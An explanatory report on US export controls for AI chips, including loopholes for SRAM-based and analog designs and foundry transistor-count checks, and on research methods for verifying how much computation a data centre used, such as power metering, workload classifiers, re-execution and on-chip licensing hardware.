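The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Applicants must show that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. They must also name remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The total TPP of a product's exports may not exceed half the total TPP its maker has shipped to American customers.

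DRAM is the kind of memory used in HBM and in ordinary memory modules. BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the rate at which data can pass between the processor and its DRAM chips, whether or not they share a package. SRAM bandwidth doesn't count. Groq's chip reads its SRAM at up to 80,000 GB/s, more than 12 times the DRAM limit, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero. The chip needs a licence because its TPP is 6,000, but based on its TPP and DRAM bandwidth alone, it would qualify for case-by-case review.

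The WSE-3 reads its SRAM at about 21 million GB/s, which the DRAM limit also doesn't count. Cerebras keeps the weights of large models in separate memory units, but the chip reaches them through a network link of only about 150 GB/s. Its TPP disqualifies it, at 12 times the January limit of 21,000. An SRAM-based chip of more ordinary size could stay below that limit and have no cap on its memory speed.

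The same is true of arithmetic done inside DRAM, known as processing-in-memory. The definition covers data moving between the processor and the memory, and processing-in-memory is designed to avoid that movement.

Officials can still refuse a licence for a chip that meets both limits. But applicants only have to supply the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, amount of DRAM in the package and peak power use. They don't have to supply the speed or size of its SRAM, so an official would have to find those elsewhere.

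BIS also restricts fast memory by controlling HBM as a separate product. Paragraph c of 3A090 covers stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold. This control makes it harder for Chinese companies to build their own GPUs, but it doesn't affect designers who use only SRAM, since they don't need HBM.

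Since November 2026, TPP has also been a measure of whole data centres. As Morrison Foerster explain, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H200s or 47 WSE-3s. If a chip's TPP is uncertain, the error in the data centre's total grows in proportion to the number of chips.

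### What "digital" leaves out

Both performance paragraphs of 3A090 apply only to chips with "one or more digital processing units". A note lists examples of chips the entry includes, such as GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and in-memory processors.

The note makes clear that memory chips with digital arithmetic circuits fall under 3A090 if they score high enough. The status of analog memory chips, which include many in-memory processors, is still unclear because an example in a note can't easily remove a condition in the text it illustrates.

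Nearly every analog chip includes some digital circuitry, at least to prepare inputs and handle results, and it is unclear whether this is enough to bring the chip within the entry. For example, a chip's analog circuits might do the equivalent of 700 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its small digital processor another 20 trillion. On a narrow reading, only the digital units count toward the threshold, so the chip's TPP is 20 × 8 = 160. On a broad reading, any digital unit brings the chip within the entry, and TPP is summed over "all processing units", including analog ones, which gives (700 + 20) × 8 = 5,760. The narrow reading better fits the grammar of the opening condition, while the broad one better fits the technical note on how to calculate TPP.

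Even on the broad reading, someone has to choose a bit length, because a voltage doesn't have one. An exporter could use the length of the digital number that the chip converts into the voltage, but the analog circuit may preserve far fewer bits.

BIS once had an answer to both problems. The first version of 3A090, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), had a separate line for analog units, which multiplied their trillions of operations per second by a fixed 8 instead of the bit length. It also defined a computing unit broadly enough to cover artificial neurons, photonic circuits and units that work with spikes. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those lines with what it called "simplified control paragraphs" and kept the word "digital". The list of examples still includes in-memory processors, as it did in 2022, when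 the entry covered analog ones too.

The loss has had little practical effect so far. Mythic, an American company, has sold an analog chip rated at 25 trillion operations per second. It would score 200 under the 2022 formula, far below any threshold. A neuromorphic chip that only adds a weight when a spike arrives performs no multiplications, so its MacTOPS could be zero under the current formula.

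Chips outside 3A090 may still be controlled. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, which in its 2022 version covers chips, digital or not, that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. Mythic's chip would have met that threshold, but the entry restricts sales to far fewer destinations than 3A090 does.

### Checking chips at the factory

A chip's designer reports its TPP, and the foundry that manufactures the chip may have no way to check the figure. The foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse its customers' designs, and a design file doesn't readily show how fast the finished chip will be. A Chinese company could order an AI chip through a shell company abroad and describe it as something weaker.

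BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January and corrected in February, reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. BIS wrote that controls would work better with "verifiable technical metrics". A foundry knows which production process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packager.

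A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in either of two ways. One is a datasheet or similar statement from a designer that BIS trusts. BIS has published a list of approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, and also accepts "authorised" designers from Taiwan and certain other places. From the end of 2026, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and then for only 180 days.

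The other way is to count transistors. The foundry, or a packager on a second approved list, can certify that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no separate figure for 2028. To estimate the count, the company multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250 mm² die counts as 25 billion. If the result is too high, the company can run a more exact count on the design file.

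These limits replaced weaker guidance from 2023 that foundries should be suspicious of packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the 3A090 thresholds. It considered a chip that passed the new test "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

Groq's chip is a counterexample. It was made at 14 nanometres, so the presumption applies, but it would pass the transistor-count test despite a TPP of 6,000, because it has only 26.8 billion transistors. The chip still falls under 3A090.a, and anyone who knows its true performance still needs a licence. But a foundry relying on the count would not detect a designer who lied about the chip's performance. Designs without HBM also get the higher limits from 2027, even though the lack of HBM is what distinguishes SRAM-based AI chips. The WSE-3, with 4 trillion transistors,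 would fail the test, but it doesn't need to pass because Cerebras is an approved designer and can state the chip's TPP.

The November 2026 rule made the transistor route harder to use for some foreign designers. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule sharply cut back the fast track through approved packagers for designers in third countries, to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies there. Export control therefore relies less on measuring the chip and more on vetting the designer. Vetting works for any kind of hardware, but an approved designer with an analog chip would still have to decide what the chip's TPP is.

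The presumption mostly doesn't cover older production lines. It never applies to a planar chip made at 28 or 40 nanometres, so a foundry can export one without counting its transistors or checking its designer's status. It also covers only logic chips, which probably leaves out most memory that does its own arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan to track AI chips from the factory onwards would have to deal with older lines too. A few companies make nearly all leading-edge logic chips, so tracking those is manageable. But many factories have older lines, including some in China that US rules can't easily reach, and most of their output goes into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. To find the AI chips in that output, an inspector would have to know what each design does.

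### Earlier units

Export officials have replaced their unit of performance several times. In the 1990s, the United States and its allies rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula gave shorter numbers less weight by multiplying each rate by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), so a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one. Under TPP, it counts only a quarter as much.

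In 2006 BIS switched to adjusted peak performance, which counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, the kind scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. Officials multiply each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 otherwise, then add the results. An AI chip with only 8- and 16-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, applications for AI chips had to state their total TPP as of August 2026, while those for other computers still had to give adjusted peak performance.

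The quickest replacement was in 3A090, where BIS dropped the interconnect limit a year after introducing it. In 2022 the entry covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, on the reasoning that large training runs need many GPUs on a fast network. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the arithmetic performance of its A100 but exchanged data at 400 GB/s. BIS later wrote that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It removed the limit in October 2023.

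That limit was also a poor fit for wafer-scale chips. Cerebras's WSE-2, then on sale, had a TPP of about 120,000, but its external bandwidth was only about 150 GB/s in each direction because most of its traffic stayed on the wafer. Read literally, the 2022 entry would have excluded one of the fastest AI chips on the market, which the 2023 entry covers.

This record suggests that an agency can replace a bad unit quickly when it controls the definition. BIS could restore the analog line by the same kind of rule that removed it, without waiting for Congress. But BIS has usually acted after a product exposed the flaw, and by then exporters may have shipped large numbers of chips.

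The control list also has an older approach, which covers computers by type, with no performance threshold. Entry 4A004 covers neural computers and optical computers this way, from laboratory prototypes to powerful machines, so whether a machine is controlled depends on how those types are defined. A neural computer must be able to change the strengths and number of its own connections in response to earlier data, which excludes a neuromorphic chip that runs a fixed model. An optical computer must represent data as light and use directly coupled optical devices for its logic. Many photonic AI chips use light only for multiplication and ordinary transistors for everything else, so they may fall outside both this entry and 3A090.

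## Accounting for a data centre's work

An export-control rating describes a chip that nobody has used yet. Once the chip is in a data centre, inspectors want to know what its owner did with it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare a site's total with its declared work, using equipment outside the chips, such as electricity meters. All three are proposals that still need research. (Counters inside the chips or taps on their network connections are another possible source of evidence.)

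Inspectors could count the hours the chips ran, estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, or look for the physical pattern that a declared job should produce. Each method involves some guesswork, so cautious inspectors would use a high estimate for the site's total computation and a low estimate for how much of it the declared work explains. If their estimates are wrong, some legitimate work will look suspicious, but they are less likely to miss secret work.

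### Explaining the chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Inspectors can count chip-hours fairly easily, for instance with a meter on the power supply to each server, plus sealed enclosures and cameras to deter tampering. It is harder to work out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

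Inspectors can calculate the model operations by the architecture method, or run part of the program with a tool that counts them. MFU is the share of the peak rate used for model operations. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to use high estimates of both the peak rate and MFU, because the faster the chips could have done the declared work, the fewer hours that work accounts for.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, about the same as an H100. They all run for 720 hours, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations. At its peak, each chip would perform about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour. The result depends on the MFU that the inspectors assume:

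| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Further operations that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 million | 0.2 million | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 1.6 million | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 75% | 3.7 million | 3.5 million | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 2.8 million | 4.4 million | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The declared run accounts for nearly all the chip-hours at 40%, but leaves more than a fifth of them unexplained at 50%. If the inspectors assume 40% when the operator reached 50%, they credit the run with 1.4 million chip-hours that it never used. The opposite error makes 1.4 million chip-hours of legitimate work look suspicious.

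Inspectors can narrow the range of plausible utilisation for GPUs because developers have published figures for many training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with what other developers achieved on similar jobs and clusters, then refining the estimate with a theoretical model of the job. They also suggest that engineers could help an honest operator reach the utilisation that inspectors assume, though this would mean sharing some technical knowledge.

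A new type of chip may have no such record. Its maker can quote a figure, but an inspector may not want to rely on a company from the operator's own country. The only ceiling that nobody can dispute is 100%. At that rate, the chips in the example could have done another 1.6 × 10^25 operations in the unexplained hours, which is more than the operator declared. A few published results would help, but programmers usually get more out of a chip as its software matures, so a good estimate from its first year could be too low by its second.

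Uncertainty about the peak rate, as with Cerebras's WSE-3, affects the estimate in the same way. However, the formula needs only the product of the peak rate and MFU, which is the number of useful operations a chip performs per hour. Inspectors with their own chips could measure this product directly by running similar jobs as fast as they can, but they would need to be about as good at programming the chip as the operator is.

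Inference is harder to account for, even on GPUs. If the operator of the same site declared 10^24 operations of chatbot use, that work would take 0.7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 2.8 million at 10%. An honest operator could report either utilisation, because operators sometimes accept low utilisation to give users faster replies.

### Why power does not give operations directly

For the second method, inspectors would estimate hardware operations from electricity use. At each moment, they multiply the chips' power by the number of operations the chips perform per joule, then add up the results over the whole period. They compare that total with:

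hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

HFU counts repeated operations and MFU does not, so the ratio of HFU to MFU that inspectors assume determines how much repetition they will accept. The cautious choice here is a low ratio, and the lowest possible is 1. If a developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the true ratio is 4/3, and a declared run of 10^25 operations involves 1.33 × 10^25 hardware operations. Inspectors who assumed a ratio of 1 would conclude that 3.3 × 10^24 operations were unaccounted for.

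Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could set a maximum ratio. Banning repetition altogether would make training considerably less efficient. The method is better suited to inference, where the ratio is normally 1. They also warn against applying the strictest versions of both methods to training, because an operator can't be expected to achieve the highest possible MFU with no repeated operations.

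The main difficulty is the number of operations per joule. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power with a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only the left-hand side. Overhead includes cooling and the electricity that a chip uses when idle. The energy per operation can vary on the same chip, because a digital circuit uses most of its energy when its transistors switch. Longer numbers make more transistors switch, and multiplying by zero makes fewer switch. Fetching a number from further away involves more wiring and memory circuits. A higher voltage increases the energy used each time a transistor switches.

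To find out how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on one Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25. Changing the number format alone typically changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, and changing the values nearly doubled it. The location of the data made only a 4% difference, but they expect a much larger effect in jobs that spend most of their time waiting for memory. They couldn't control the machine's voltage, so they estimated from physics that it could add another factor of about 1.5.

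Suppose a meter shows that a group of A100s used 5 gigawatt-hours while they were busy. At those measured extremes of energy per operation, the chips could have performed between 9 × 10^23 and 2.3 × 10^25 operations. If the inspectors know that all the work used 16-bit floating point, they can narrow the energy per operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the total to between 8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations. They still couldn't tell whether the total was above the EU's threshold of 10^25, because the threshold falls within that range.

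Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared work a perfect meter could miss. They express it as a fraction of what the chip could do in the whole period, working flat out in the declared number format. The limit is the smaller of these two amounts:

h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

(1 − h) × γ

The first amount comes from energy. The declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, and its energy per operation could be between r_low and r_high. The inspectors have to allow for the higher figure, so any energy the declared work did not need could have gone into hidden operations, each using at least r_hidden. The term b accounts for uncertainty about overhead. The second amount comes from time. The declared work leaves at most 1 − h of the period free, and γ is how much faster the hidden work could run in a shorter number format.

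For 16-bit declared work on the A100, r_high is 2.19, r_low is 1.10, r_hidden is 0.51 and γ is 2. The card's overhead could be anywhere from about 60 to 101 watts, which makes b about 0.26. The worst case for the inspectors is when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Both amounts are then 1.16, so the inspectors can't use the meter to rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in the declared format over the entire period.

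That figure is an upper limit that real programs might not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Power readings are therefore weak evidence on their own. They are much more useful when inspectors can rerun the declared work under the conditions they observed. Under the tightest restrictions considered, the limit fell to 0.059. These results come from A100 cards in a laboratory, and the energy readings came from the cards' own counters, which the researchers could trust but an inspector might not.

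Inspectors would need a new set of reference measurements for every type of chip. For each number format, they would have to measure the energy per operation with different data, in different parts of memory, and across the chip's range of clock speeds and voltages. Readings at one setting would not be enough, because power rises faster than the operation rate as clock speed increases. Inspectors would also need the chip's idle power in its various states, and some idea of how temperature and ageing affect it. For a chip that computes only when signals arrive, they would also have to vary how active the signals are.

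A few standard meters can measure a whole building's power use, but their readings include the power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling as well as the AI chips. Metering each AI chip separately avoids this problem, but it could mean redesigning thousands of servers to fit the meters.

### Matching a job's physical signature

The third method goes back to counting chip-hours, but without estimating utilisation:

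chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the physical signature expected of a verified job

A signature might be a pattern of power use over time, or of data entering and leaving the machines. If the pattern expected of the declared run shows up in 7.0 million of the site's 7.2 million chip-hours, only 0.2 million remain unexplained, whether the chips ran at 40% or 50% utilisation. Cautious inspectors would count only clear matches and treat doubtful hours as unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to learn what pattern to expect: inspectors could run the job on similar hardware of their own, or someone could predict the pattern with a model of the job.

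Researchers have so far worked on the easier problem of telling training from other kinds of work. The method needs more than this, since two training runs could look much alike. But it would be enough to enforce some agreements. If a treaty restricted only training, inspectors could set aside the hours that were clearly inference and concentrate on the rest.

Ansari reports an early result in which classifiers trained on data from MIT's Supercloud, a research computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The data included measurements such as power, network traffic and how busy the processors were, and came from users who were not trying to hide anything.

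In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, and their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would have about 300 flagged as training at any moment, so inspectors would need to combine readings over many chips or a longer period.

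These readings come from inside the chip, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on such readings by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They sampled the current ten million times a second and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The probe detects only changes in current, so it could be used to identify a job but not to measure the total energy that the second method needs.

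A power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in power readings. It drifts as parts of the cluster slow down or recover, so they tracked it with a method that astronomers use to search for gravitational waves. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

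The recordings in that experiment were simulated. The training part of the simulation came from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference part themselves. They also assumed that one job accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power. Some ordinary work, such as inference in large, regular batches, could set off a false alarm because the method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself. Batteries that smooth the site's demand to protect the electricity grid could hide the rhythm of training, unless the inspectors put their meter between the batteries and the chips.

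It is unclear how well any of these classifiers would work on a new kind of chip. The best evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who trained their classifier on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, with at least 99% accuracy every time. When they trained it on just one model, it did much worse on some of the others, and classifiers trained on a consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. Training on a varied set of GPUs can therefore prepare a classifier for another GPU, but every chip in the study came from Nvidia, so it remains untested whether the classifier would recognise a training workload on a chip with a different design.

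The physical explanations for the signatures give some reason to doubt that they would carry over to new chips. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stood out mainly when the GPU updated the weights, probably because memory speed limits that step and leaves the arithmetic circuits idle. The circuits might not idle in the same way on a chip with much faster memory. The rhythm in a building's power comes from chips waiting for one another. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed the power of a single A100, which had no other chips to wait for, by only about 0.4%. Inspectors would therefore need labelled recordings from each new type of chip, and the maker or an operator would have to cooperate to produce them.

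Jobs are harder to identify when operators disguise them to avoid detection. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised jobs when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. The disguises usually slowed training or made it less efficient. In Kimpson and colleagues' small-scale tests, the only disguise that often evaded detection by the building meter increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%.

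### Running part of the work again

The first two methods start from the number of declared operations and the third from a declared job, so inspectors have to check that the declared work happened. They can do this by re-execution, which means running part of the work again. For training, Baker and colleagues build on a 2021 scheme called proof-of-learning.

The developer saves checkpoints during training. A checkpoint contains the model's weights at that moment and, for most training methods, running averages that the program uses to calculate the next update to the weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, the weights alone take about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. The developer also keeps the code, the random seeds, and the training data in the order the program used it.

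The inspectors then choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and rerun only the training between them. Each check starts from a checkpoint the developer supplied, so small numerical differences have little time to grow.

Suppose the developer of the 10^25-operation run saved 1,000 checkpoints, so that each stretch between checkpoints took about 10^22 operations. If a tenth of the stretches were false, inspectors who repeated 29 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This would take 2.9 × 10^23 operations, or about a month on 230 of the same chips at 50% utilisation. If only 1% were false, the inspectors would need about 260 checks and would have to repeat a quarter of the training run, so they would also want tests that need little compute and can be applied to every stretch, such as checking whether the weights change abruptly between two checkpoints.

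A successful check shows that the declared data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next. It does not prove that the operator trained the model that way, because someone might fabricate records that pass. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that several research groups had found ways to fool proof-of-learning. Baker and colleagues list further tests to make this harder. For instance, inspectors could require the starting weights and data order to be verifiably random, or check that each checkpoint shows unusually strong memorisation of the data just used to train it.

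Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and random ordering doesn't suit all kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model often generates its training data during training, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance. Compute accounting itself provides some protection, because an operator that has explained nearly all its chip-hours has little computing power left for making false records.

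Re-execution also works for other jobs. For inference, the inspectors would rerun a random sample of users' requests. The operator would have to store the requests and responses, which could be sensitive. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. A physics simulation can save checkpoints much as a training run does.

### How much difference to allow

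The inspectors' result may not exactly match the operator's, even if everyone is honest. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, explains that inspectors can demand identical results if the model, the software and the type of device are all fixed, and the software always adds numbers in the same order. If any of these varies, the inspectors need a statistical test that allows for harmless differences.

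There is no standard tolerance. A tolerance has to be larger than the difference between two honest runs and smaller than the effect of any change a cheater would want to hide. Baker and colleagues report that random variation in the hardware looked small compared with signs of cheating in some training experiments. But those signs came from known ways of cheating, and a tolerance wide enough to cover several types of chip would make new methods harder to detect. An analog chip would need a tolerance even for repeated runs on the same device, because its results contain noise.

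Different GPUs can disagree even on a very short calculation. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this example:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The two large numbers cancel, so the correct answer is 0.002. Given 16-bit inputs, the matrix circuits of an Nvidia A100 return 0.0020, while those of the slightly newer L40S return 0. Each chip gives the same answer every time. The two chips' answers differ because their circuits handle intermediate sums differently, and Nvidia has not published all the details.

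Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured such differences on the A100, the L40S and the H100 in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. They ran seven matrix multiplications with the same inputs on all three chips, using Nvidia's standard software and 32-bit arithmetic. None of the seven results was the same on all three chips. The differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output, but when two chips gave different results, at least 88% of the numbers in the output differed.

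When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can determine which one a language model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, who ran reasoning models under 12 combinations of hardware and settings. They found that nearly every answer eventually diverged, and that an answer's length could vary by up to 9,000 word-pieces.

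An inspector would learn little by generating the text again. A better check would be to feed the recorded answer into the model and compare the probabilities it assigns to each word-piece. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much these probabilities vary on three Nvidia GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910, which gives inspectors some evidence for how much variation to allow on another maker's chip.

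Training has the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training runs on three types of GPU diverged even with the same software version and random seed, and with settings meant to remove randomness. This is the main reason for inspectors to use trusted copies of the operator's own hardware. With a different chip, they couldn't easily tell an innocent rounding difference from a small deliberate change. Even with the same type of chip, they might have fewer than the operator, and dividing the work differently can change the order of the additions, so the software would have to keep that order fixed.

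Two recent systems could reduce the need for identical hardware. One is software by Cooper and colleagues that uses only standard 32-bit arithmetic and fixes the order of every addition according to the size of the matrices. With it, the three GPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results on all seven multiplications. In principle, another maker's digital chip could match them if it followed the same arithmetic standard. But the operator would have to use the software for the original work and give up the GPU's fastest circuits for those calculations. The software also covers only the matrix multiplications with a model's weights, and Cooper and colleagues tested it on inference, not training.

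Badash and colleagues, by contrast, left the operator's software unchanged. They worked out how the matrix circuits in three generations of Nvidia GPU round and add numbers, then reproduced the calculations on an ordinary processor. The results matched exactly in three number formats, including for matrices of 4,096 × 4,096. The method requires inspectors to know which GPU the operator used, and someone must already have studied its circuits. Researchers would have to repeat the tests from the beginning for a new digital chip. An ordinary processor is also far slower than a GPU, so inspectors could check only small samples.

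Inspectors may have to obtain chips themselves. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides can inspect and guard, so that the inspectors can trust the results while the operator's code and weights stay secret. Buying a few hundred GPUs is relatively simple because many companies sell and rent them. A less common chip may have only one supplier, and the inspectors would need assurance that its maker had not altered the chips they received.

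The requirements for a new chip therefore depend on the method:

| Method | What inspectors need for each type of chip |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours | A clear unit to count, a peak rate in agreed operations, and evidence of the best utilisation on similar jobs |
| Operations from power | Energy per operation for each number format, with different data, memory use and voltages, and the range of idle power |
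| Physical signatures | Labelled recordings of known jobs, and patterns that stay recognisable from one run to the next |
| Re-execution | Weights that they can save and reload, results that repeat within a known margin, and trusted copies of the chip or an exact emulator |

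## Meters and checks in or beside the chip

A power reading from outside a GPU can't show whether the chip ran a few operations that use a lot of energy or many that use little. Circuits inside the chip could count the operations, and a secure device beside it could check what goes in and out. Researchers have proposed several such designs, mostly for Nvidia's GPUs. Some only report on the chip's work, while others could also stop it.

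### Counters that GPUs already have

The cheapest option is to adapt a GPU's performance counters, which are small circuits that each count a particular kind of event. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. According to a RAND study that Ansari cites, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic on its links to other devices.

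The counters would work as a meter if the chip regularly sent their totals to a regulator with a digital signature. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret number (the private key) can produce, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. With some extra logic, the chip could also slow down or stop when its total reached a maximum set by a licence.

This meter would count hardware operations, including any that the developer repeats to save memory. For some events, such as instructions, someone would have to convert the counts into operations. For instance, one common matrix instruction on Nvidia's A100 performs 2,048 multiply-accumulates, and the number differs for other instructions and chips.

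Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest on-chip design against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging and a device's low-level software (firmware) can access them. The counters would work better for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate.

### Blocks that check a licence

James Petrie, one of the designers of the guarantee processor described below, has also proposed spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the die. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. The block also holds a usage allowance, which falls as the chip computes.

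To top up the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence containing that number. The block then checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and raises the allowance if the signature is valid. The block generates a new number each time, so the owner can't reuse a licence. If the allowance runs out, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip stops working properly.

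These blocks count usage but provide no information about the job. A licence for 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 23 days at 50% utilisation. A licence for a set number of clock cycles would instead limit running time, regardless of utilisation.

Each block needs just under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small blocks could also include good defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even if those defences made every block five times larger, the total would be only 2.5%. Because the blocks are spread out, an attacker has to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure protects them all.

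RAND researchers have suggested a gentler version called offline licensing, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Intel has already sold a related product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes FlexHEG, a design that puts a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the processor, the chip and all the chip's memory. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.

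The guarantee processor would read all the data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip, and some of the chip's internal state. The processor could work out the number of operations from the sizes of the calculations in the instructions and add it to a running total.

Guarantee processors in different enclosures could exchange signed messages and combine their totals. The owner of a large cluster could then prove that a model took fewer than, say, 10^25 operations to train, without revealing the exact figure or how the model works.

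The processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for any job above a certain size. It might have to install a firmware update every three months or so, and would block the AI chip if it missed one. The chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could control changes to the rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the private key and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

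One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a successful attack on the guarantee processor would defeat the whole scheme. The processor could also slow the chip, because it would have to handle the traffic on the H100's links to other GPUs, which can carry up to 900 gigabytes per second. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record of what a chip ran. It builds on two security features that many companies already use to protect their data. With secure boot, the chip checks the signature on its firmware at startup and runs only firmware that the chip's maker has approved. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's work so that the owner of the machine can't read it. An H100 in this mode can produce a signed report identifying its firmware and settings, based on keys that Nvidia fuses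 into the chip at the factory.

That report doesn't describe the training run. A certificate could do so only if trusted system software logged the programs the chip ran and where it kept the model and data. In a related scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, firmware would occasionally copy the weights from the chip's memory and record a digital fingerprint of the copy. Inspectors could later check whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the declared run.

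With a certificate, inspectors can calculate the number of operations from the logged programs and how many times each one ran, provided the log is complete, so they don't need a running count. Baker and colleagues think on-chip security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification approach. They also list major unsolved problems. A developer might disguise one program as another, and inspectors need a way to check that the circuits in a finished chip match the published design.

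Confidential computing used to be limited to one GPU at a time, so it couldn't protect a large training run. Nvidia has since extended it to the links between GPUs, and in January 2026 it announced a version covering a rack of 72. Physical security is still a weak point. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. The keys also defeated Nvidia's GPU protection, because it relies partly on the server's main processor.

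### Taps on the links between chips

A network tap sits on the cables or circuit boards between chips and records the data passing through, so it measures bytes rather than operations. Inspectors would compare the recorded traffic with the declared job, for instance by re-running a small part of the job and checking that it produces the same data.

At full speed, the links of one H100 would carry about 78 petabytes a day, so a tap would probably have to store fingerprints of most of the traffic and keep only samples in full. An ordinary tap only monitors traffic, so it also can't stop a chip. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG as an advanced tap that can also block traffic.

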